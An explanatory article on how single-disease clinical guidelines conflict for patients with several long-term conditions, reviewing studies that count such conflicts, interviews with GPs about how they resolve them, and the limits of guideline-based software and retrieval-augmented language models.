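# Conflicting Clinical Guidelines for Coexisting Conditions and Their Lessons for AI Decision Support

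## What a guideline conflict is

A clinical guideline is a set of care recommendations published by a professional society or health authority. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists use guidelines to decide which tests to order, which drugs to prescribe and when to stop them. Most guidelines cover a single disease, but many patients have several, and the standard treatment for one disease can harm a patient who also has another. A guideline conflict occurs when following one recommendation means breaking another that also applies to the patient, or defeating its purpose. These conflicts now also arise in software that draws on guidelines, from the warning systems built into medical records to AI systems that answer medical questions.

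### How a guideline is made

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issues national health guidance for England. In its manual for guideline developers, last updated in October 2025, NICE (2014) describes a process that begins with a scope, a document that defines which people and issues the guideline will cover. The developers turn the scope into review questions, search the literature for relevant studies, and appraise them. A committee then interprets the evidence and writes the recommendations, and outside organisations comment on a draft before publication.

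Review questions about treatments usually have four parts: a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) give detailed guidance on framing such questions. A committee on arthritis might ask whether, in adults with osteoarthritis of the knee (the population), an anti-inflammatory tablet (the intervention) reduces pain (the outcome) more than paracetamol does (the comparison). The committee sets its focus on one disease when it defines the population, before anyone has looked at a study.

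Many guideline groups then grade the evidence with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *Co-produced evidence-based recommendations for cascade screening and secondary prevention*, a recent guideline for the relatives of people with disease of the aorta in the chest, used this system. For each outcome, the team rated its certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials started at high and observational studies at low. The team lowered a rating for problems such as bias, imprecise results or "indirectness", which means that the people or treatments studied differ from those in the question. It raised the rating of observational evidence for reasons such as a very large effect.

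The last step is to make the recommendation. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, reserve strong recommendations for treatments whose benefits clearly outweigh their harms and burdens, and in general for evidence of high or moderate certainty. When the balance is less clear, they make the recommendation conditional. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, a strong recommendation suggests that all or almost all people would choose the treatment. This judgement is about the population in the guideline's question, and it applies to a patient with three other diseases only if those diseases leave the balance of benefit and harm roughly unchanged. NICE acknowledges this limit. It describes its recommendations as suitable for "most people with a specific condition or need" and expects professionals to combine them with their own judgement.

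### Why most guidelines cover one disease

Researchers often exclude people with other conditions from their trials, because a mixed group of participants makes a treatment's effect harder to isolate. Millar, Dowell and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical guidelines*, cite a study in which 81% of randomised trials in high-impact journals had excluded patients with coexisting conditions. They add that drug companies have a commercial reason to choose participants who will show the most benefit and the least harm. Trials that do admit patients with coexisting conditions rarely include enough of them to show whether the treatment works differently in this group. A committee writing a guideline for patients with several diseases would often have little evidence to use.

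Medicine's division into specialties has the same effect. Cardiologists write guidelines for heart disease and nephrologists for kidney disease, and each group has its own priorities. General practitioners see the whole patient but have a small part in the writing. Millar and colleagues report that primary care physicians made up 17% of the 2,495 contributors to 176 Canadian guidelines. Committees also cannot write a guideline for every combination of conditions, since 20 common conditions yield 4,845 different sets of four.

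Guideline bodies check their documents against each other to a limited extent. When a NICE committee finds that a published NICE guideline has already addressed a similar review question, it can link to the existing recommendations, write new ones from the same evidence, or ask for a fresh review. This keeps two committees from accidentally answering the same question differently. It helps less when the questions differ. If one committee asks what relieves knee pain and another asks which drugs worsen heart failure, their answers may still conflict in a patient who has both conditions.

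### How many patients have several conditions

Multimorbidity means two or more long-term conditions in the same person. The older term, comorbidity, refers to conditions that occur alongside one main disease. *Adoption of Clinical Decision Support in Multimorbidity* (Fraccaro, Arguello Casteleiro and colleagues, 2015) explains that no condition is considered central in multimorbidity.

About half of American adults have two or more chronic conditions. Watson, Wiltz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Multiple Chronic Conditions Among US Adults, By Life Stage*, analysed a national telephone survey covering twelve conditions. In 2023, 27.1% of people aged 18 to 34 reported at least two of the twelve, as did 52.7% of those aged 35 to 64 and 78.8% of those aged 65 or over. The list includes obesity and high cholesterol, which are common at every age and raise the figures.

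Estimates of how common multimorbidity is depend heavily on which list of conditions is used. MacRae, McMinn and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of varying the number and selection of conditions*, searched the 2015 records of 1.17 million patients at English general practices for 80 conditions. They found multimorbidity in 40.5% of patients overall, rising from 20.4% of people in their twenties to 51.5% of people in their fifties and 93.4% of people aged 80 or over. When they applied nine lists published by other researchers to the same patients, the overall figure ranged from 11.1% to 36.4%. Coleman, in *Multiple long-term conditions affect more than 14 per cent of English population*, reports that a larger study of more than 60 million people in England found a figure of nearly 15%. No single percentage deserves much trust, but all of these studies show a steep rise with age, and most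 of the oldest patients have multimorbidity.

Estimates of multimorbidity also depend on which records researchers use. Isaac, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in multimorbidity estimates due to clinical coding*, studied 7.2 million English adults who had at least two conditions in their combined general practice and hospital records. General practice records alone identified 92.3% of them as having multimorbidity, and hospital records alone identified 63.2%. Software that reads only hospital records would therefore miss multimorbidity in more than a third of these patients, along with any resulting guideline conflicts.

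### Three types of conflict

Guidelines are easier to compare when every recommendation is written in the same form, "if condition C holds, do A." Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, put recommendations from 12 Chinese guidelines into this form and sorted pairs of them using two comparisons.

The first step is to compare the conditions under which each recommendation applies. The two groups of patients who meet them may be identical, one may contain the other, or they may overlap only partly. If no patient can meet both conditions, the two recommendations never apply together and the comparison can stop. The second step is to compare the actions, which are opposed when one allows a treatment that the other prohibits. Opposed actions give three types of conflict, one for each way the two groups can share patients.

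| Type | How the conditions relate | Who receives opposite advice |
|---|---|---|
| Direct conflict | C₁ and C₂ hold for exactly the same patients | Everyone in the group |
| Subgroup conflict | Everyone who meets C₁ also meets C₂, but not the reverse | Everyone in the narrower group |
| Overlap conflict | Some patients meet both; others meet only C₁ or only C₂ | Only the patients who meet both |

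Xie and Du's own names for these are intrinsic, implication and local conflict.

An invented patient makes the types concrete. She is 74 and has osteoarthritis of the knee, heart failure and chronic kidney disease. Paracetamol has not controlled her knee pain. Suppose that her three guidelines contain these rules, simplified here:

1. If the patient has painful osteoarthritis, offer a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), such as ibuprofen or naproxen.
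2. If the patient has heart failure, do not give an NSAID.
3. If the patient has chronic kidney disease, do not give an NSAID.

The danger in the first rule arises because NSAIDs relieve pain by blocking the production of prostaglandins, which also help keep blood flowing through a diseased kidney. With fewer prostaglandins, the kidney filters less blood and the body retains salt and water, which strains a weak heart. *Advancing multimorbidity management in primary care* (Aramrat, Choksomngam et al., 2022) gives some NSAIDs as an example of medicines unsuitable for a patient with both kidney disease and heart disease.

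Rule 1 has an overlap conflict with both rule 2 and rule 3. It causes no difficulty for the many people with osteoarthritis whose hearts and kidneys are healthy, and many people with heart failure have no arthritis and no reason to want an NSAID. The rules contradict each other only for people like this woman. This can happen without any of the three committees making a mistake, and a reader who checked each guideline separately would find nothing wrong.

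A small change to the rules changes the type of conflict. If a second arthritis society published the rule "if the patient has painful osteoarthritis, do not give an NSAID", it would create a direct conflict with rule 1 for every patient with the disease, including those with no other condition. If its rule covered only people with both osteoarthritis and kidney disease, it would create a subgroup conflict, because rule 1 also covers all of those people.

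Xie and Du's real cases concern SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that lower blood sugar and also protect the heart and kidneys. In their example of a direct conflict, one rule is to continue the drug in patients on dialysis or close to needing it, and another is to stop it in the same patients. In their example of an overlap conflict, one rule recommends the drug for people with diabetes and reduced kidney function, and another recommends against it for people whose low blood pressure causes symptoms. Overlap conflicts were by far the most common type in the guidelines they studied.

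How to resolve a conflict depends on its type. A direct conflict usually comes from a dispute about the evidence or an old edition still in circulation, and experts can settle it once for everybody. In a subgroup conflict, the narrower rule should often take precedence because it was written for those patients. An overlap conflict may have no general answer, because the right choice can depend on how bad the patient's pain is, how weak their heart is, and what they would give up for relief.

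This scheme misses one kind of conflict. Suppose the woman's heart failure guideline had no rule about NSAIDs but recommended a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys shed fluid. NSAIDs weaken diuretics. Her doctor could prescribe both drugs, follow both guidelines exactly, and still leave her with swollen legs. Xie and Du's test detects a conflict only when one rule allows a treatment that another prohibits, so it would class these two rules as unrelated. Aramrat and colleagues describe a similar case in which a frail, malnourished patient with diabetes and high cholesterol needs more calories, but strictly following the dietary advice for both diseases makes that nearly impossible. To detect such conflicts, a person or program needs information about what each treatment is for and what it does in the body.

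### What is often counted as a conflict

A contraindication is a circumstance in which a clinician should not give a treatment. Nearly every drug has some, and by convention the prohibition normally takes priority. If the arthritis guideline lists heart failure and kidney disease as exceptions to rule 1, the rules don't contradict each other. If it doesn't, they contradict each other on paper, and most doctors would draw on their training and withhold the ibuprofen. A program that holds only the three rules can't do this unless somebody enters the priority. Xie and Du's formulas for subgroup and overlap conflicts exclude pairs marked "SpecPrior", which appears to stand for an agreed priority of this kind. Contraindications and conflicts can be hard to tell apart. Xie and Du's low-blood-pressure example looks a lot like an ordinary contraindication, but withholding the drug also deprives the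 patient of some kidney protection, and they treat it as a conflict between the two aims. Similarly, everyone may agree to withhold the arthritis patient's ibuprofen, but she still has knee pain.

Xie and Du use a separate term, "disagreement", for two rules that point the same way but differ in strength. Their published example of a subgroup conflict seems to be one of these. It concerns the diabetes drug metformin and the eGFR, a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter, where lower is worse. One rule is to avoid metformin below an eGFR of 45, and the other contraindicates it below 30. A doctor whose patient has an eGFR of 25 can satisfy both by not prescribing metformin. Their test set also gives direct and subgroup conflicts the same labels as disagreements, so a count of conflicts based on it may include pairs of rules that a doctor could follow together. When one guideline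 simply omits a treatment that another recommends, that is even weaker evidence of conflict. Xie and Du point out that cardiology guidelines for heart failure call for four types of drug, including a beta-blocker, while kidney guidelines emphasise three and do not require the beta-blocker. A doctor can still prescribe all four without contradicting the kidney guidelines.

Thresholds are harder to classify. Older guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors often ruled the drugs out below an eGFR of 30, and newer ones lowered the limit to 20 or 25 or dropped it for some uses. An old and a new guideline can therefore give the same advice for a patient at 40 and opposite advice for one at 25. The contradiction about the second patient is real, but the publication date will usually resolve it. The date doesn't help with another example from Xie and Du, in which two guidelines from 2023 contradict each other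 on one of these drugs at an eGFR of 30 to 45.

The last thing to distinguish from a guideline conflict is the total burden of treatment. Millar and colleagues applied the guidelines to a hypothetical 72-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure, osteoporosis, chronic lung disease and depression. The guidelines led to nine medicines, well into polypharmacy (the use of many medicines at once, often defined as five or more), along with lifestyle advice, referrals to several other professionals and scheduled screening visits. They found only one theoretical drug interaction. They also cite an American study of patients with three long-term conditions, who would need 6 to 13 medicines a day and an average of 50 to 70 hours a month to follow all their guidelines. Recommendations can all be compatible with one another and still add up to more than a person can manage, so a check that compares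 them two at a time will never find this problem.

### Software that uses guidelines

Decision-support software advises clinicians about particular patients. A familiar example is the warning a doctor sees when prescribing two drugs that interact. Fraccaro and colleagues observe that the rules behind these warnings take little account of the patient's wider situation and can produce so many irrelevant warnings that doctors begin to ignore the relevant ones too.

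Before software can apply a whole guideline, someone has to translate the text into a computable guideline, a version in a formal language that a program can run against a patient's record. "Reduced kidney function" might become a test for an eGFR below a stated number. The translation is slow because experts do much of it by hand and have to decide what each vague phrase means. Developers have worked on computable guidelines since the early 2000s, and some of their systems check for interactions between guidelines. Aramrat and colleagues judged in 2022 that these systems were still far from routine clinical use because they were hard to adapt to new settings.

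A language model is an AI system that learns from a large body of text and answers questions in ordinary language. It needs no hand-made rules, so a doctor can type in the woman's three diagnoses and ask what to do about her knee. The answer may rest on anything in the training text, including outdated guidelines. Many medical systems therefore add retrieval, which finds relevant documents and places them in the model's input so that the answer rests on them. Retrieval can supply the current guideline, but it does not by itself reconcile two current guidelines. If a search for "knee osteoarthritis pain" returns only the arthritis guideline, nothing in the retrieved text would indicate that the drug is dangerous for her. A wider search may return all three guidelines, which give opposite instructions about the same drug, possibly with no indication of which should prevail.

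## Document studies of how often guidelines conflict

Most estimates of how often guidelines conflict come from researchers who read the documents side by side. Some apply several guidelines to one hypothetical patient, and others compare recommendations across a set of guidelines. A few studies have matched guidelines to real patients' diagnoses or prescriptions, which gives a better idea of how many people the conflicts affect.

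### Five guidelines for one patient

Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, reviewed leading guidelines for nine diseases common among older Americans. They imagined a 79-year-old woman with five of these diseases: type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease that narrows the airways). They combined the recommendations for all five into a single plan. Where the guidelines left a choice, the researchers chose generic drugs with few daily doses and preferred those that could treat two of her conditions, so the plan was about as simple and cheap as the guidelines allowed.

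She would still take 12 drugs. That meant 19 doses a day at five different times, plus a weekly tablet for her bones. The drugs would cost $406 a month without insurance. The most expensive was omeprazole, which she needed to protect her stomach from naproxen, the NSAID she took for arthritis. The guidelines also called for 14 non-drug activities, including regular exercise and a diet that had to combine the advice for diabetes and high blood pressure.

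Boyd and colleagues listed the ways these treatments could interfere with each other or with her other diseases. Naproxen can raise her blood pressure and weaken her diuretic, and it makes bleeding more likely when she also takes the aspirin her diabetes guideline recommends. The diuretic can raise her blood sugar, though they note this effect is probably small. The calcium she takes for osteoporosis may lower the level of her other osteoporosis drug.

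They describe only one outright contradiction, which is about exercise. The osteoporosis guideline recommends weight-bearing exercise, and the diabetes guideline cautions that some people with advanced nerve damage should avoid it. This is an overlap conflict and would affect the woman only if she had such nerve damage. Most of the other problems come from combining treatments, so Xie and Du's test would miss them.

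The result also depends a good deal on the choice of patient. Millar and colleagues' hypothetical patient had depression instead of osteoarthritis, and the guidelines for her conditions produced only one theoretical drug interaction. The two studies used different guidelines and appeared 13 years apart, which may explain some of the difference. But naproxen alone accounts for several of the interactions on Boyd and colleagues' list, and a woman without arthritis would have had no reason to take it.

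### Drugs from twelve guidelines

Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues argue in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* (2015) that studies of carefully chosen hypothetical patients probably overstate the problem. They started instead from three NICE guidelines, on type 2 diabetes, depression and heart failure, and added nine on conditions that often accompany these, such as osteoarthritis and chronic kidney disease. A general practitioner and two pharmacists listed every drug the 12 guidelines recommended starting as long-term treatment. They then looked up the drugs from the three main guidelines in the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard drug reference for British prescribers.

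The panel counted a drug-disease interaction when the BNF advised against a drug for all or most people with one of the other conditions. For chronic kidney disease only, they also counted advice to change the dose. They counted a drug-drug interaction when the BNF rated a combination of two recommended drugs as "potentially serious", meaning that doctors should avoid it or use it only with caution and monitoring.

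| Guideline | Drugs or drug classes | Drug-disease interactions | Of these, with chronic kidney disease | Drug-drug interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 23 | 32 | 27 | 133 |
| Depression | 13 | 6 | 6 | 89 |
| Heart failure | 11 | 10 | 10 | 111 |

Chronic kidney disease accounts for 43 of the 48 drug-disease interactions. The other five are between diabetes drugs and heart failure, and the panel found none with the remaining ten conditions. But 22 of the 43 kidney entries are dose changes, and some drugs must appear twice. The diabetes guideline, for example, has four first-line drugs (drugs for all or nearly all patients) but five first-line kidney entries. Metformin is probably one of the repeats, because doctors should review its dose when the eGFR falls below 45 and avoid it below 30. Without the dose changes, 26 interactions remain, 21 of them with kidney disease.

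Drug-drug interactions were far more common, though only about a fifth of them involved a first-line drug. The usual danger with the diabetes guideline was harm to the heart and circulation, such as a severe drop in blood pressure. The most common danger with the heart failure guideline was bleeding, since some of these patients take warfarin or aspirin.

The guidelines warned about very few of these combinations. The diabetes guideline mentioned two of its 133, and the heart failure guideline discussed none of its 111. The depression guideline warned only that selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), its first-choice antidepressants, increase the risk of bleeding in people who take NSAIDs or aspirin. The 12 guidelines date from 2006 to 2011. NICE has since replaced several, including the one on depression, so the exact counts are out of date.

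### Guidelines on the same subject

Guidelines from different organisations can also disagree about the same disease, which is where direct conflicts and subgroup conflicts tend to arise. *Recommendations for the primary prevention of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease in primary care* (Bredehorst, González-González and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 guidelines on preventing a first heart attack, stroke or related disease. The researchers sorted 581 recommendations into 124 clusters, each of which answered one clinical question. Another 136 topics appeared in only one guideline, so they could not be compared. The researchers rated the clusters on what the recommendations advised, how strongly, and how good the evidence was.

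They judged 44 of the 124 clusters (35%) to be consistent. Of the other 80, they rated 11 as highly inconsistent, 12 as moderately inconsistent and 57 as slightly inconsistent. Most of the slight inconsistencies are probably not contradictions, so the guidelines probably contradict each other on well under two-thirds of the questions. In one slightly inconsistent cluster, for example, the guidelines all advise smokers to quit and differ mainly in the support they suggest, so a doctor could follow one without breaking another.

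Some of the highly inconsistent clusters contain contradictions. One guideline favours a systematic search for people at high risk of heart disease, another favours assessing people when they happen to visit, and a third advises against systematic searches. In other clusters, the disagreement is milder than the label suggests. On statins for people aged 75 and over, one guideline suggests considering them for some patients and another finds too little evidence to judge. A moderate inconsistency can still matter to a patient. One recommendation sets the threshold for hazardous drinking at 30 grams of alcohol a day, and three others set it at 20 grams for men, so a man who drinks 25 grams a day is a hazardous drinker under three of the recommendations but not the fourth.

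The rating scale has a large effect on these figures. *The Systematic Guideline Review*, a 2009 study that used an earlier version of the method on heart failure guidelines, found 25 of 35 recommendations consistent (71%). Bredehorst and colleagues added a category for slight inconsistency. If they had counted the 57 clusters in that category as consistent, their figure would have been 81%.

The consistency results also depend on how they divided the questions. They framed narrower questions about drugs than about lifestyle, and they acknowledge that this pushed more of the drug clusters towards high consistency or high inconsistency. Advice against routine aspirin is one of their four most consistent clusters, yet three of the six guidelines that discuss aspirin recommend deciding case by case.

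Differences in wording and thresholds can still change who gets treated. *Comparison of Patients Classified as High-Risk between International Cardiovascular Disease Primary Prevention* (2024) compared how the Australian, English and American guidelines classify the same people. Only 45.6% of participants counted as high-risk under both the Australian and the American guidelines when judged by clinical characteristics.

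### What the recommendations leave out

A guideline can also fail a patient with several diseases by giving no advice about the combination. Tseng, Brar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?*, examined 2,509 recommendations in 18 Canadian guidelines published between 2012 and 2018. They checked whether each recommendation contained the information a doctor would need to adapt it, but did not count conflicts. Of the recommendations, 72% mentioned only the guideline's own disease, 72% gave no age, sex or ethnicity, and 66% gave no health outcome.

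The missing outcomes are a particular problem when two treatments are incompatible, because the doctor has to compare what each would achieve. Even recommendations that named an outcome, such as fewer hospital admissions, often didn't quantify it. Fewer than 1% gave a measure such as the number needed to treat, the number of people who must receive a treatment for one of them to benefit. A guideline's supporting text may contain some of this information, but a doctor or program that reads only the recommendations will miss it.

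The guidelines also used at least seven systems for grading evidence. The same evidence may be graded A in one guideline and B in another, so a doctor cannot settle a conflict by comparing grades. Tseng and colleagues report that inconsistent formats and grades have hampered a project to harmonise Canada's guidelines on heart disease.

British guidelines have similar gaps, even though a single national body writes them. *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions* (Pretorius, Bartle and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 NICE guidelines and found that 55 gave some advice about at least one coexisting condition. However, the guidelines covered 379 (9%) of the 4,256 possible pairings of a guideline's own condition with another condition mentioned anywhere in the set.

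The guidelines covered 30% of pairings of conditions in the same body system, but only 7% of pairings across different systems. In the heart and circulation guidelines, coverage was 44% and 5%. *Current Guidelines Have Limited Applicability to Patients with Comorbid Conditions* (2011) had found the same pattern in an earlier set of 20 guidelines, where 46 of the 59 recommendations about coexisting disease concerned related conditions. Specialists seem to cover the combinations they see in their own clinics. Guidelines are therefore less likely to mention conflicts in the care of a patient with arthritis and heart failure, which different specialties treat.

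The 9% figure makes coverage look worse than it is, since many of the 4,256 pairings are rare or don't affect treatment, and Pretorius and colleagues do not expect a guideline to address them all. Backman, Weber and colleagues (2017) state in *Assessing the extent of drug interactions among patients with multimorbidity* that only four of NICE's 250 guidelines account for more than one condition. That is hard to reconcile with 55 out of 56 unless they meant guidelines written about several conditions together, and not guidelines that only mention a second condition.

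### Why pairs are not patients

Dumbreck and colleagues' study counts each interacting pair of drugs once, regardless of how many patients are likely to take both. Statins, a first-line treatment in diabetes, can damage muscle when taken with ciclosporin, a second-line drug for rheumatoid arthritis. But only 1.4% of people with type 2 diabetes also have rheumatoid arthritis, and few of those take ciclosporin. SSRIs interact with tramadol, a common painkiller. More than 27% of people with depression also have a painful condition, so many of them may receive both drugs.

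About 4% of people with depression have kidney disease, compared with 14% of those with type 2 diabetes and 23% of those with heart failure. An interaction with kidney disease therefore deserves more space in the heart failure guideline than in the depression guideline, regardless of how many such interactions each contains.

A potential interaction also does not always cause harm. The BNF's "potentially serious" label describes how severe the harm would be, not how likely it is. For example, taking an SSRI with tramadol can cause serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction that can kill. The risk appears to be low, but researchers have measured it poorly. Trials measure benefits better than harms and often exclude patients with coexisting conditions, so many drug combinations have no good estimate of harm.

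Counts of pairs also don't show whether the patient has another treatment option. Dumbreck and colleagues describe a 72-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes who already has heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and chronic kidney disease. His heart failure rules out the diabetes drug pioglitazone, and sulphonylureas, another group of diabetes drugs, interact with his warfarin. He can still take metformin at his level of kidney function if his doctor monitors it, and he chooses to start it. A tally of his guidelines would record several interactions, even though he has a reasonable treatment.

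The choice of reference book also affects the count. The manufacturer's information for amitriptyline, an antidepressant, listed any past heart attack as a contraindication, while the BNF listed only the recovery period immediately afterwards. A team that used the manufacturer's information would have found an extra interaction for everyone with an old heart attack. Dumbreck and colleagues may also have missed problems because they left out drugs for short-term illnesses, such as antibiotics and brief courses of NSAIDs.

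### Counts of real patients

Markun, Holzer and colleagues (2014), in *Therapeutic Conflicts in Emergency Department Patients with Multimorbidity*, applied guidelines to the records of 166 patients whom University Hospital Zurich had admitted from its emergency department to a medical ward in January 2009. Each patient had at least two active conditions, and the average was 6.6 active diagnoses. Junior doctors looked up the recommended treatments for each diagnosis and checked them against the patient's other conditions, and senior doctors rated the conflicts. A conflict was major if another condition absolutely ruled out the treatment, as when a patient with a clot in the lung needs a blood thinner but is bleeding from the gut. It was minor if doctors could still give the treatment with precautions.

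The study found 239 conflicts between guidelines, affecting 82 patients (49% of the group). Major conflicts affected 29% of patients, and each additional diagnosis raised the number of conflicts by 23% on average. The patients were unusually sick people at a specialist hospital. More than a fifth had active cancer, and more than a tenth had received an organ transplant. Nearly half of the major conflicts involved an infection in someone whose treatment suppressed the immune system. The share of patients with conflicts would probably be much lower in an ordinary general practice.

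Markun and colleagues did not count a conflict if an equally effective alternative would avoid it. A patient with diabetes and severe kidney failure should not take metformin, for example, but can take insulin instead. Kidney failure was one of the most common diagnoses in the group, yet it accounted for only about a fifth of the conflicts, compared with roughly nine-tenths of the drug-disease interactions in Dumbreck and colleagues' study. The studies differed in their patients and treatments, and also in what they counted, since Dumbreck and colleagues included kidney problems that a lower dose would solve.

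Lorgunpai, Grammas and colleagues (2014), in *Potential Therapeutic Competition in Community-Living Older Adults in the U.S.*, studied the drugs taken by 5,815 Americans aged 65 or over. The data came from a national survey whose interviewers inspected medicine containers in people's homes. The researchers looked for "therapeutic competition", in which a drug that guidelines recommend for one condition may worsen another. Of the 91 possible pairs among 14 common conditions, 25 had at least one such drug. In the sample, 22.6% of people were taking such a drug.

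Their data show that the frequency of a pair of conditions poorly predicts the number of people at risk. High blood pressure with osteoarthritis was the most common competing pair, with 2,309 people, but only 123 of them took a COX-2 inhibitor, the type of anti-inflammatory drug in question. COPD with acid reflux or a stomach ulcer was about one-sixth as common, with 364 people, yet 170 of them took a corticosteroid. The corticosteroid figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers did not separate inhaled steroids from tablets, which can have different effects on the rest of the body.

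The 22.6% figure is broader than Dumbreck and colleagues' definition because it includes drugs that carry some risk but that doctors have good reason to prescribe, such as beta-blockers for someone with both heart disease and COPD. Lorgunpai and colleagues say that many people taking such drugs probably benefited overall. The figure is also narrower in one respect, because the survey had no data on medicines bought without a prescription and did not include chronic kidney disease among its 14 conditions. It would therefore miss a woman with kidney disease who bought ibuprofen for her knee.

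Lorgunpai and colleagues also checked whether doctors avoided the competing drugs. They made 37 comparisons of people with and without the second condition. Those with the condition were less likely to take the drug in only six comparisons and more likely to take it in five. Most of the rest showed no clear difference. Some doctors may have overlooked the second condition, and others may have decided that the benefit was worth the risk, but the prescribing data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

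## Interview and survey studies of what clinicians do

Other researchers have asked doctors to explain their choices, mostly in interview studies with general practitioners (GPs). Damarell, Morgan and Tieman (2020), in *General practitioner strategies for managing patients with multimorbidity*, combined 33 of these studies, published between 2010 and 2018 and involving 593 GPs in 14 countries. They labelled the ideas in the GPs' words line by line, then grouped the labels into themes. This method shows the range of reasons doctors give but not how common each reason is, because interviewers usually choose participants for variety and don't ask them all the same questions.

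### What makes the choice difficult

Damarell and colleagues identify three main difficulties. Guidelines offer little help with combinations of diseases, health services split a patient's care between people who communicate poorly, and doctors are often unsure what their decisions will lead to.

The GPs knew how poorly trials represent their patients. One described weighing unmeasurable harm against unmeasurable benefit, often without knowing which was greater. They had even less guidance on deprescribing, which means reducing or stopping long-term medicines under medical supervision. Some thought guidelines would improve if more GPs helped to write them, but the Dutch experience suggests that this wouldn't be enough. Dutch GPs lead the development of their national guidelines, yet the 25 GPs interviewed for *How GPs value guidelines applied to patients with multimorbidity* (Luijks, Lucassen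 and colleagues, 2015) still considered guidelines less useful for elderly patients and complex cases.

Divided care adds to the problem. GPs often learn late, or never, why a hospital has started or stopped a drug, and many hesitate to stop one that a specialist started. Jennings (2025), in *Problematic polypharmacy and unintentional prescribing cascades*, quotes a GP whose patient was taking drugs to lower his blood pressure, a drug to raise it, one to make him pass urine and another to stop him. At least two of these seem to have treated the effects of the others, although each specialist had probably responded sensibly to the problem they were treating.

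When GPs are uncertain, some leave a patient's drugs alone until an event such as a fall forces a decision. Others treat more than they think necessary because they expect more criticism for leaving a treatment out. Short appointments add to the problem, since a GP with ten minutes may have time only for the most urgent complaint and have to postpone reviewing the patient's medicines.

### Ranking conditions and accepting a compromise

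Damarell and colleagues report that GPs cope by protecting a long relationship with the patient, using what they know of the patient's life to adapt treatment, and organising consultations to gain time and limit risk. These general habits don't explain which recommendation a doctor drops when two clash. The most detailed source on that is Sinnott's *Development of an intervention to support medication management in patients with multimorbidity* (2016). Sinnott had reviewed ten earlier interview studies and found few examples of specific diseases whose treatments conflict. In 2013 she interviewed 20 Irish GPs about 51 of their own patients, using the medical records to help them remember what they had done. On average, the patients had 8.3 chronic conditions and took 10.6 regular medicines.

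Many of these GPs ranked the conditions and compromised on treating the less important ones. One let the blood sugar of a 77-year-old man with diabetes, heart failure and seven other diseases run higher than the guidelines advise, reasoning that his life expectancy was already limited and that diabetes was unlikely to kill him. Another kept a 64-year-old man on diuretics that made his urinary symptoms worse, reasoning that the greater threat to his life was his heart and kidneys, "not getting up at night to pee".

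A third GP put comfort ahead of disease control, the opposite of the choice made for the man with urinary symptoms. When a higher dose of heart failure drugs made a 71-year-old woman dizzy, the GP returned to the last dose that had caused no symptoms. Both decisions could be right, since dizziness can cause a dangerous fall and a disturbed night usually doesn't. But the GPs seem to have compared these risks in their heads, without figures for either.

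Clinicians often drop preventive treatment first. The Dutch GPs in Luijks and colleagues' study tended to follow guidelines when the recommended treatment relieved pain or breathlessness, when the patient was younger, or when the patient's diseases called for similar treatment. They were more willing to drop preventive measures for older patients, particularly measures with side effects, because they doubted that these patients would benefit as much. *Deprescribing medications for older adults in the primary care context* (Gillespie, Harrison and Mullan, 2018) describes an American survey in which doctors ranked their reasons for stopping drugs. Cognitive impairment came first, followed by limited life expectancy, the wishes of the patient or family, the number of medicines, and how much help the patient needed with daily life.

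Sinnott calls the GPs' general approach "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who argued in 1956 that people with incomplete information can't compare every option, so they stop looking once they find an acceptable one. These GPs settled for care that was good enough for a particular patient. Sometimes they relaxed a target, as with the 77-year-old's blood sugar, or made what they called a best guess, usually when a symptom such as breathlessness had several possible causes.

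The GPs also negotiated with patients by offering a lower dose, a shorter course or a safer substitute, or by reducing a drug gradually. For example, an 81-year-old man with high blood pressure and a recent heart attack asked for anti-inflammatory drugs for his worsening joint pain. His GP thought that a flat refusal wouldn't work and that they needed to reach an agreement. This case is close to the conflict between guidelines for arthritis and heart failure.

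Stokes, Tumilty and colleagues (2017) found the same behaviour when they interviewed 12 GPs and four nurses for *Multimorbidity, clinical decision making and health care delivery in New Zealand*. One GP said that a patient with back pain would ideally lose 20 kilograms and stop taking painkillers, but that his condition was stable and the present arrangement was "not a bad situation".

The Irish GPs were also reluctant to change the drugs of a patient who seemed stable, even when the list was very long. They felt reassured if a specialist or a guideline had once justified a drug, often years earlier. This is the weakest form of satisficing, because a GP who renews 14 prescriptions on the grounds that nothing has gone wrong may not have compared any risks. Relaxing a blood sugar target at least involves weighing one risk against another.

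### Using the patient's goals

A conflict between two treatments is easier to settle if the doctor knows what the patient most wants to achieve or avoid. GPs in many of the studies said they took such goals into account, especially near the end of life, when they gave most weight to comfort and quality of life. They usually learned about these goals over years of ordinary conversation and seldom asked about them systematically. Luijks, Lagro-Janssen and van Weel (2016), in *Multimorbidity and the primary healthcare perspective*, report that Dutch GPs took particular care to protect their relationship with the patient when the best treatment was uncertain or in dispute.

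GPs differed in how much they let patients decide. Some of the Irish GPs thought that patients with the most complex needs preferred to leave decisions to them, and one said they would "just worry about it myself". Younger GPs, and those who had known the patient for less time, were more inclined to explain the uncertainty and share the decision. A close relationship could even make these conversations harder. Several GPs avoided suggesting that an elderly patient stop a preventive drug because they feared the patient would think the GP had given up on them.

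Patients may be more open to stopping medicines than doctors expect. Gillespie and colleagues cite surveys of older adults in Australia, Canada and Singapore in which between 71% and 93% said they would consider stopping a medicine if their doctor thought it possible. Nearly as many, or more, thought that all their medicines were necessary. The question was hypothetical, and some respondents would no doubt hesitate over a particular drug, but the answers suggest that many patients are waiting for their doctor to raise the subject.

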